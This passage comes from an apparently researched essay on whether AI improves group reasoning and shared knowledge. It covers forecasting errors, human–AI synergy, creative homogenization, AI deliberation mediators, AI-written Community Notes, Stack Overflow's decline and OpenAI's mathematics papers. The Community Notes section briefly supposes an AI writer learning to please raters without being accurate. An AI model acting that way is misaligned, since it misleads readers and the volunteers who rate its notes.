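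Halpin's claim about "the goal of AI" is too broad, because the field includes companies, governments, academics and volunteers who want different things. His argument is stronger when applied to who can change the result. A reader who finds a mistake in Wikipedia can correct it, and other editors can dispute the correction in public. Someone whose forum posts helped to train a language model can't revise what it learned from them and usually can't find out whether it learned anything. Farrell and Shalizi point out that researchers can trace a model's output back to particular texts and authors, but this requires access to the model and its training data, which a company can refuse.

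## Do groups reason better when AI joins them?

If AI adds to what human groups can do, groups should reach better answers with it than without it. Researchers can test this, but they have to measure the group's accuracy separately from its members' accuracy, because a tool can make every member more accurate and the group as a whole less accurate.

### Why a group can beat its members

A group's accuracy depends partly on its members' competence, since people who know nothing about a question won't answer it well by pooling their guesses. It also depends on diversity, or how much their mistakes differ, because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Independence helps preserve this diversity. If everyone hears the boss's guess first, they may all repeat her mistake. The group also needs a good way to combine its members' views, such as taking an average, because following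 whoever talks longest ignores what the others know.

For numerical guesses, the diversity prediction theorem gives the exact relationship:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses.

The group's error is the difference between its average guess and the truth. The variance is the average squared difference between each guess and that average. Each person's error is the sum of two differences: her guess minus the group's average, and that average minus the truth. The theorem follows from squaring these sums and averaging them over the group. The cross terms cancel because the guesses' differences from their average add up to zero. The theorem therefore holds for any set of guesses, however inaccurate.

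Suppose three organisers guess that 80, 110 and 125 people will come to a concert, and 100 come. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. Their average guess is 105, and the variance of the guesses around it is 350. The group's squared error is 375 − 350, or 25, which is lower than any member's.

Now suppose each organiser first consults the same AI system, which estimates 108, and moves halfway towards that estimate. The guesses become 94, 109 and 116.5. All three are closer to the truth, and the average individual error falls from 375 to 129.75. But the variance falls even more, from 350 to 87.5, so the group's error rises from 25 to 42.25.

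Each organiser had good reason to use the system, since its estimate of 108 was closer to the truth than any of their own guesses. However, the average of their guesses was closer still, and it erred in the same direction as the system. By moving their guesses halfway to 108, they gave the system as much weight as the three of them combined.

The group would have gained from any estimate between 85 and 105, and an estimate of 95 would have brought its average to 100. Even an estimate of 86, which is less accurate than 108, would have reduced the group's error to 20.25, because it would have offset the organisers' tendency to guess too high. In this example, an AI system that is more accurate than the group's average always helps, and a less accurate one can help if it errs in the other direction.

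A larger group has more accuracy to lose. If a thousand people make independent errors, their average estimate may be very close to the truth. But if they all move halfway towards an estimate that is 8 too high, the average will be about 4 too high, and adding another thousand people who do the same won't correct it.

But diversity is not valuable in itself. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) cites the social scientist Scott Page for the claim that diversity can sometimes matter more than individual ability. The theorem doesn't establish this, because a wild guess increases the average individual error as well as the variance. A fourth organiser who guessed 10 would increase the variance from 350 to about 1,955, but would also increase the group's error from 25 to about 352.

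### Better than a person, or better than either?

Many studies of AI assistance test only whether people do better with AI than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this improvement augmentation and distinguishes it from synergy, in which the person and the AI system together do better than either does alone.

Their meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by 0.23 standard deviations, so someone who cared only about the results would have done better, on average, to use the stronger one alone.

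A hospital that must by law have a doctor make each diagnosis needs to know whether AI helps the doctor, while a company that can use AI with or without a person needs to know whether the combination is better than AI alone. People who say humans and AI achieve more together often mean synergy but cite evidence of augmentation.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate on each of two tasks. People scored 81 per cent on their own at recognising birds, and 90 with the AI. They scored 55 per cent on their own at spotting fake hotel reviews, and 69 with the AI, which was still four points below the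 AI alone.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. They suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, once an AI overtakes people, they have fewer useful corrections to make and are worse at knowing which of their corrections are useful. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence level made no significant difference, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes such displays will make human oversight work.

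The type of task mattered as well. Human–AI combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, but this gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may benefit because it mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. Only three experiments deliberately gave people and AI separate parts of a task. They also showed an average gain, but it was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

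AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023 and now outperform people at more tasks, so combining the two probably reduces accuracy more often than it did then. The overall average of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide to today's systems. The finding that the effect depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task is more likely to still hold, at least where people still give the final answer after seeing the AI's.

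The meta-analysis excluded tasks that people or AI could not do at all on their own, which would be the clearest cases of extension. It also measured how well each task was done, so it could not detect the organisers' problem, which appears only when someone combines the answers of many people who used the same system.

### Better stories, less variety

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser ran a creative writing experiment in which some writers received plot ideas from a language model and others did not. According to *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), the writers who received AI ideas produced stories that scored higher on novelty and usefulness, and the least creative writers gained the most. But their stories were also more alike, because the writers stayed close to the model's suggestions.

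The organisers' guesses show that this is not a paradox, although *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) calls it a genuine one. Each writer can improve her story with an idea from the model, even if a hundred other writers use a similar idea.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to stories, because a story has no correct value. The harm from similarity depends on what people want the stories for. An editor who needs one decent story benefits if the average story improves. An editor compiling an anthology needs the stories to differ, and so does one who will read fifty and publish the best, because fifty stories with the same plot give her hardly more choice than one.

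Later studies often find the same combination of gains and losses. *One Tool, One Taste?* describes a field study of a crowdsourcing challenge in which people working with AI proposed more feasible and valuable but less novel solutions than people working alone. In another study, people who used ChatGPT to generate ideas produced less distinct ideas than people who used a different creativity tool. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, also reports individual gains alongside less diverse ideas. But the results varied greatly between studies, and only the choice of AI model consistently explained higher creativity.

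*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* reports that, in three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, essays by people added two to eight times as much to the diversity of a collection as essays by GPT-4. Because GPT-4 wrote its essays alone, this result doesn't show how similar people's essays become when they write with the model's help.

Similar effects appear outside writing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. AI feedback improved their play, but they converged on similar opening moves. Another study found that professional Go players became more inventive after AlphaGo, but it compared new moves with those in past games, whereas the chess study compared players with each other. The findings can both be true, because players could abandon old moves and still adopt the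 same new ones.

The narrowing may depend on how people use AI. *One Tool, One Taste?* cites a review which found that the effect depends on when AI enters the creative process. *Diverse AI Personas* proposes giving the AI a range of characters, so that users don't all receive the same kind of suggestion. This could add variety, but characters that run on the same model may still share its blind spots. According to *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), earlier studies tested only a few fixed arrangements of AI systems, tasks and users. They showed that diversity can shrink, but not which design choices would preserve it.

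### A mediator for people who disagree

Public deliberation can work well and still take too long. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, cite the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates revised them through repeated consultation. The result won wide praise, but the process took 20 years.

An AI mediator might speed up such discussions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Members of a small group, usually five people, each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many statements that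 the group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system treats these rankings as votes to select the leading drafts. The members then rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system revises the statement, and the members rank the new versions.

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six people and choosing one member of each at random to mediate. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers adjusted for length.

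The machine's lead was modest, and the human mediators were trained amateurs, not professionals, who had no chance to revise their statements in response to criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at expressing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

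The criticism stage provides better evidence that the system was extending the group's own thinking. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more effort into it. Tessler and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 50 groups, in which the system used the participants' criticisms to produce some revisions and produced others without seeing them. The groups ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher, so the criticisms added something that the system had not worked out from the participants' first opinions.

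Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions without a mediator. The same team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of people in the UK. In their 2026 paper, they add that the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than the minority's share of the group. They also acknowledge that relatively little research has tested how well language models support deliberation.

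A group can agree more without reasoning better. When three people estimate attendance, their estimates can move closer together but further from the true number. What the voting age should be has no such true answer, and a shared position is useful because it lets a group act. But most political questions also involve facts, such as whether 16-year-olds would vote. If the AI mediator's statement gets those facts wrong, everyone may converge on the same mistake. Tessler and colleagues found that bias in the AI did not explain the shifts in opinion, but they mainly measured success by whether people endorsed the statement.

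Some critics object to the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system seeking consensus may work against real deliberation, in which people are free to keep disagreeing. On Volpe's reading, even Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

AI can also improve a discussion without bringing people's positions closer together. In a randomised trial, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed position on the policy under discussion, so the group kept its diversity of views.

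### Fact-checking on X

Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced fact-checking system, offers a test outside the laboratory. Volunteers write short notes about misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, so fifty supporters of the same party count for less than a smaller but more varied group. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models should write notes but only people should rate them. X has worked this way since it admitted the first AI writer in September 2025.

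For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On the raw figures, about 18 per cent of the human notes reached helpful status, compared with 13 per cent of the AI's. But an AI writer can see a post only after enough users have flagged it, so most of its notes came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score.

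To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher on average than the human notes (0.21 compared with 0.18), but were not significantly more likely to reach helpful status. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings tied 71 per cent of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in about 54 per cent of the remaining cases. The AI therefore did at least as well as the volunteers, and perhaps slightly better.

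Raters thought the AI cited better sources and used more neutral language. But those who found fault with a note were more likely to call it unnecessary if the AI had written it (37 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for human notes), often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. The comparison is also imperfect because some of the volunteers were already consulting AI, as shown by the 2.6 per cent of human notes that linked to Grok, X's own chatbot.

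The operators of Community Notes have since built a much larger AI writer. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), it wrote 41 per cent of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 per cent of those rated helpful. Its notes took up only 22 per cent of volunteers' ratings, partly because it deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after three ratings.

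Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI and 30 per cent only from people, so each covered posts that the other did not. But volunteers might have written notes on some of the AI-only posts if the AI had not done so first.

Their own figures suggest that AI may have displaced some human work. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025, just before X admitted AI writers, and September 2026. If people wrote 100 helpful notes a day before, the total is now 186. If the large AI writer still produces 52 per cent of them, everyone else, including other AI writers, produces about 89, so human output would have fallen by at least a tenth. The calculation is rough, because the share comes from June and the growth figure from September, and it does not show that AI caused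 the fall. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) had already found problems with recruiting and keeping human writers, and it left open how AI would affect their participation.

The volunteers still decide which notes X shows, but they have less influence over which drafts reach them. The large AI writer uses a model trained on past ratings to write notes that people will find helpful, and other models filter the drafts before anyone sees them. Like a flattering chatbot, the AI writer could also learn to please raters without being accurate. Li and Bakker's evidence on this is indirect but fairly reassuring, since critics of the notes called AI and human notes incorrect at similar rates.

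X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Since February 2026, a language model has drafted "collaborative" notes and revised them after volunteers rated them and suggested changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* and found that human feedback improved them. But only 1.8 per cent of the collaborative notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 per cent of notes written by people alone.

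This doesn't show that people and AI write worse notes together. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, whereas the median human note had 23. X treats each revision as a new note, so ratings don't carry over. Only 41 per cent of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second. About three-quarters of the posts had no other kind of note, so they may also have been harder to check. But joint writing clearly requires a lot of work from volunteers. Their role is also odd, because they make suggestions and the AI system decides which to accept. The system incorporated 38 per cent of their criticisms of sources but only 4 per cent of comments that objected to the use of AI.

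### Supporting a group or standing in for it

AI supports a group best when people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. The concert organisers could have written down their guesses and then added the AI's guess of 108 as a fourth. The average of the four would have been 105.75, with a squared error of about 33. This is worse than the 25 they got without AI but better than the 42.25 when all three moved halfway towards the AI's guess. They could also have given the AI more or less weight later, once they knew how accurate it usually was. If people record only what they think after consulting the AI, nobody can separate their knowledge from its influence.

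AI can also help group members share what they already know. Brookings' *The most important question when designing AI* (2024) describes work by Westby and Riedl on teams whose members each held a different clue to a mystery. In simulations, prompts telling one player which teammate to ask for evidence improved the team's performance by 16 per cent, though real teams might benefit less. Westby and Riedl also built an AI model of each player, and teams of these models, working only from the players' chat logs, did 11 per cent better than the human teams. Unlike the prompts, which would help people reason together, these models did the reasoning for them.

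The Habermas Machine could be used either way. It predicts how people would vote, but they then vote themselves and can reject what it has written. An organiser in a hurry could skip that step and publish the predicted winner as the group's opinion. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further and explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. It points out that AI mediators save human mediators time, but participants still have to read, write and come back. Representatives would remove that burden, but people might then never hear an objection that would have changed their minds.

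When AI alone outperforms people, the human contribution can become a formality or even a source of error. The people who checked hotel reviews would have been more accurate if they had accepted every one of the AI's answers. Having the final say also gave them little real control, because they were poor at telling when the AI was wrong. People can still contribute a lot when they know something the system doesn't, such as that a post is a joke. They also have to decide what they want, which AI can't do for them however well it drafts. A group voting on an AI-written statement can still reject it because it doesn't reflect what its members believe.

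## Does AI add to shared knowledge or use it up?

If people ask a language model instead of a public forum, each may get a better answer but leave less for others, and for later models, to learn from. AI could therefore use up the knowledge it draws on unless people and machines add to the public record as fast as it goes out of date.

### A stock that needs topping up

Suppose a society has 100 units of useful public knowledge. Each year 5 per cent goes out of date, as software changes and diseases evolve, and contributors add 5 units, so the stock stays at 100. If contributions fall by a quarter, to 3.75 units, the next year's stock is 95 + 3.75, or 98.75. It keeps falling towards 75, where the yearly loss is also 3.75 units. People might not notice for a long time, because after ten years the stock would still be about 90. AI could prevent the decline by supplying 1.25 units a year.

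Those 1.25 units would have to be new, checked and public. A chatbot that repeats an answer from an old forum helps its user but adds nothing to shared knowledge. Even an original solution adds nothing if it stays in a private conversation.

This invented model treats all knowledge as interchangeable, so a new theorem could make up for a missing explanation of a software bug. It also assumes that knowledge goes out of date at a constant rate and that contributors keep adding 3.75 units a year however small the stock becomes. The last assumption matters most, because it lets the stock level off at a smaller size. If people instead build on what is already there, their yearly contributions might equal 5 per cent of the stock. A fall of a quarter, to 3.75 per cent, would then shrink the stock by 1.25 per cent every year until almost nothing was left.

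### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers have asked and answered questions in public since 2008. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2023) compared it with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics forums, all of which had users who were less likely to turn to ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6 per cent relative to the other sites. A general loss of interest in such forums is therefore unlikely to explain the fall. Users' votes on posts stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the quality of the posts had not changed much.

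*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that a later version of the study put the fall at about a quarter within six months. The decline has since become much steeper. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than two million questions about 30 programming languages and found that, by November 2025, new questions were about 80 per cent below the level predicted by the pre-ChatGPT trend. Extending a two-year trend three years forward is risky, but a gap this large is unlikely to be an artefact.

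Easy questions were the first to decline. A language model sorted a sample of 54,600 questions about Python, the most common language on the site, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the sample to 7 per cent, while advanced ones rose from 15 per cent to 54 per cent. Easy questions declined mainly in popular topics, where models had the most material to learn from.

Han and colleagues conclude that the more complex knowledge persists, but these figures are shares of a much smaller total. If the old trend would have produced 100 questions, 15 of them advanced, an 80 per cent drop would leave 20, of which 54 per cent, or about 11, would be advanced. This is a rough calculation, because the 80 per cent covers all 30 languages and the shares cover only Python, but it suggests that people are asking fewer hard questions too.

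The fall in questions probably overstates the loss of knowledge. The site's archive already answers many easy questions on popular topics, so repeating them would have added little. But beginners used to start by asking such questions, and Han and colleagues worry that newcomers are losing a way into the field. Volunteers may also lose their reason to take part if a chatbot gives the help they used to give.

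Some of the missing knowledge may also have moved elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers could be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, where researchers who count public posts would not find it. A fix in a company's wiki is still useful to the company, but a student elsewhere can't read it or correct it. If an AI developer trains a model on private chats, the student may get a fix from them through the model, but she can't see where it came from or who disagreed with it.

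Wikipedia shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Lyu and colleagues, cited in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), found that people read and wrote fewer articles in areas where ChatGPT was a good substitute. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views were about 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024. Editors usually start out as readers, so fewer visits could lead to fewer editors, though they don't by themselves make the encyclopedia worse.

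### When people have less reason to learn

Acemoglu and colleagues ask what would happen if people contributed less as AI improved. Their model distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from knowledge of a particular case. A doctor who investigates a puzzling illness learns about her patient and, as a by-product, something about the disease that other doctors can use. An accurate AI system can diagnose the patient for her, so she has less reason to investigate. She and the patient may both be better off, but other doctors learn nothing from the case.

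General knowledge, by contrast, increases her effort. The more doctors already know about diseases, the more she can do with what she learns about one patient, so investigating is more worthwhile. If general knowledge shrinks, she puts in less effort, as in the second version of the invented model.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by X, the precision with which people can estimate a changing fact that everyone needs. It changes from one period to the next according to

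1/X(next) = 1/(X + λE) + Σ².

Here E is people's total learning effort, λ is how much public knowledge each unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. For example, if X is 4, λE is 1 and Σ² is 0.05, then 1/X(next) is 1/(4 + 1) + 0.05, or 0.25, so X stays at 4. If λE falls to 0.75 and stays there, X settles at about 3.5. A permanent fall in effort therefore lowers knowledge to a new stable level, and knowledge collapses only if effort keeps falling as knowledge does.

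Whether this happens depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. In the model, collapse can become self-reinforcing only if the elasticity of effort is above 4, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in the reward for extra learning reduces effort by more than 4 per cent. With an elasticity of 5, a 10 per cent fall in the reward would cut effort by about 41 per cent. When the elasticity is above 4, a society loses all its general knowledge unless it starts with more than a threshold amount. More accurate AI raises this threshold, and beyond a certain accuracy no starting stock is large enough. With an elasticity below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but some of it survives.

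As Kallel and El Louadi note, Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate this elasticity. It probably differs between fields. Medical schools require years of study however capable AI is, while someone who writes small programs as a hobby can stop learning at any time. The model shows that a collapse is possible under certain conditions but not how likely it is.

The model also assumes that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. This is reasonable for a doctor who has to interpret the advice, but a patient can recover by taking the right pill without understanding why it works. If AI systems can carry out their own advice, people might lose their general knowledge and still get good results. They would then be worse at noticing bad advice, a loss of control that the model doesn't measure.

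Another objection is that real generations overlap. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for using identical generations that make one choice about effort and never meet. Older people could teach younger ones what they learned before AI, which would at least slow a collapse.

The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension where AI generates useful data. Some general knowledge then survives even if people stop learning, but their other conclusions still hold as long as the data can't fully replace human effort. In the invented stock example, AI has to supply its 1.25 units reliably, and more if human contributions keep falling.

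Some of the proposed remedies are much more practical than others. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the MIT paper, describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible, and a hospital would struggle to justify choosing a less accurate system. Better ways of sharing what people learn, such as public forums and open repositories, are much easier to defend. In the model, they always make people better off because they also make learning more worthwhile.

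AI could help to pool what people know, depending on how it is designed. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model a system that learns from people's beliefs and passes a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting the training data reliably improves what people learn. Specialised systems that use local or topic-specific data do better than a single system for everybody.

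Andrew Peterson had earlier used "knowledge collapse" for a different danger. In his account, AI makes common views so easy to find that people stop looking for unusual ones, and the range of what a society knows narrows. This can happen even if people learn as much as before, though they can resist it if they recognise the value of rarer sources.

### Models that learn from models

A related loss can occur inside AI systems. Kallel and El Louadi describe experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which models trained repeatedly on their own output degenerated. In this process, known as model collapse, rare material disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions an unusual remedy. Even a model that mentioned it at exactly the same rate would have a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out of all 1,000 new texts it wrote. If that happened, a model trained only on those texts could not learn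 about the remedy.

Developers can prevent this loss by keeping the original 1,000 texts in the training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in experiments that models did not collapse when model output was added to the human data instead of replacing it. Developers can also check model output before training on it, for example by running a program and discarding it if it fails, so that mistakes don't build up. But checking won't bring back an idea that no longer appears in any of the texts.

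Old human data can preserve variety, but it can't describe a programming library that comes out next year. A person or system has to try the library and record what happens. Model collapse is therefore easier to avoid than a shortage of new knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi also warn against treating model collapse as evidence that human knowledge will collapse, because the first is a statistical process and the second depends on incentives and institutions.

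### More papers on fewer topics

In science, AI may increase the number of contributions while reducing their range. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those that involved AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a fall of nearly 5 per cent in the range of topics studied and of 22 per cent in scientists' engagement with one another's work.

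The study can't show that AI caused all of this, since productive scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI. It also covers decades of machine learning, so it is not mainly a study of chatbots. But the pattern resembles the one among short-story writers, whose individual work improved while their stories as a group became less varied. The invented stock would not reflect this problem either, because it counts ten papers on one protein the same as ten papers on ten proteins.

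AI could lead scientists to duplicate each other's work. Guilbeault and colleagues describe research that predicts which papers will be near-simultaneous discoveries by people working independently in overlapping areas. If AI draws more scientists to the same data-rich topics, more of them may discover the same thing at once while other questions go unstudied.

### From forgotten answers to new proofs

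Mathematics offers the best evidence that AI can add to shared knowledge, because mathematicians can often determine whether a result is new and correct. Early claims failed that test. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found solutions that were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, said "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The search was still useful because it made forgotten results available again, but it added no new mathematics.

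By May 2026, OpenAI had a much stronger example. An unreleased model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Mentat's *The redemption proof*, an unsigned web article, reports that Bloom co-wrote a paper verifying the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof has already led to further work, and presents ten more results that solve or make substantial progress on long-standing problems.

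On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, which its model had produced from about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 per cent. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, so most are general proofs. The model's success rate, 372 out of about 4,000, is about 9 per cent, well below the 45 per cent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. But each result cost very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars of computing, so the model could produce a lot of mathematics even at a low success rate.

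About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A Lean proof is strong evidence that the steps are valid, but the statement it proves may not be the one mathematicians wanted to prove. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched.

The remaining 58 per cent depend on human readers to check them. OpenAI wrote in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Within a day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the errors in an internal audit, while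 Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

Three of the 722 papers have been withdrawn, a small share that reflects very little checking. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted, has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

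Even so, the collection would contain nothing new only if it had a very large number of undiscovered errors. AI can therefore add to public knowledge, at least in a field where people can state problems exactly and computers can check much of the work. But the 372 results can't replace the missing posts on Stack Overflow, because a proof about the geometry of thin needles doesn't help someone whose program crashes after an update.

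Reviewing the manuscripts also takes time that mathematicians could have spent on their own research, and AI can now produce proofs much faster than people can read them. If each manuscript took one expert a month, reviewing them all would take about 60 years of work. OpenAI had already acknowledged in February that correctness is hard to establish without expert review, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents attempts at ten research problems.

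AI's effect on what mathematicians do is less predictable than in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own result amid rumours of an AI proof. Quanta Magazine also reports that the mathematician van Doorn decided to finish his projects while he was still better at mathematics than AI, because he wanted them to be his. AI made these people work harder for a time, but they may only have brought forward work they would have done later. A mathematician who expects AI to beat her to a result in five years may not start on it at all.

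Mathematicians may also become less willing to share unfinished ideas. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas for the solution it published in September. OpenAI denies this. Whether or not the allegation is true, the suspicion could lead others to keep promising ideas to themselves. Those ideas would then be missing from shared knowledge, and counting published proofs would not reveal the loss.

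### Proofs that few people understand

Several mathematicians have struggled to read the new manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work, according to Infobae.

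A result can be useful before anyone understands it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm can solve a certain logic puzzle much faster than brute force. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* explains that hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis to argue that other problems have no fast solution. If the disproof is correct, those arguments no longer work, and researchers have a reason to look again for faster methods, even if they don't yet understand why the hypothesis is false.

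People also often rely on knowledge they don't understand. An engineer may use a formula without having seen its proof, but she can find a colleague or a textbook to explain when it applies. If no one can follow a model's proof, people depend on the model to work out what else the proof implies. The laboratory players who learned a machine's strategy could still use it after the machine was gone. A mathematician who knows only that a theorem is true can use the theorem but can't apply the method behind it to her next problem.

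A Lean proof doesn't solve this problem and can even hide it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the accompanying paper, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader could therefore study the paper without learning the argument the computer checked.

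Willison (2026) recounts that the mathematician Terence Tao has described a future of "big mathematics", in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. The October release only partly fits this description. Some mathematicians suspect that the model itself chose some of the questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the suspicion is right, people would contribute to those results mainly by working out afterwards what they mean.

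This work can only begin once the proofs are public. OpenAI also announced in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics, but it has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it. Caution is sensible with such a claim, and the committee wants to be convinced before it publishes anything. But while the proof is withheld, it adds nothing to public knowledge, even if it is correct. The advisory group had recommended the day before that companies should not choose in advance who sees their results first, because this makes access unequal and lends the company the chosen researchers' reputation. It prefers that companies release results through scientific repositories they don't control.

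The reviewers of the Exponential Time Hypothesis result, two of whom helped propose the hypothesis, stress that their participation does not certify that the result is correct. They have also asked their field how to reward people who check and explain AI results, and how to support students. Universities have usually given most credit to whoever proves a theorem first. If a machine does that, a student who spends a year making its proof understandable may do more for human knowledge than one who adds another result, but she will need funding for that work.

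## Could humans and AI become a single evolutionary unit?

A mathematician who relies on an AI model to explain a proof the model produced is still separate from the model. Some biologists ask whether such dependence could go much further. Several times in the history of life, organisms that once lived apart have merged so completely that they now reproduce only together. If that ever happened to people and AI, both would be parts of something larger, and which part was in charge would matter a great deal.

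### How a bacterium became part of a cell

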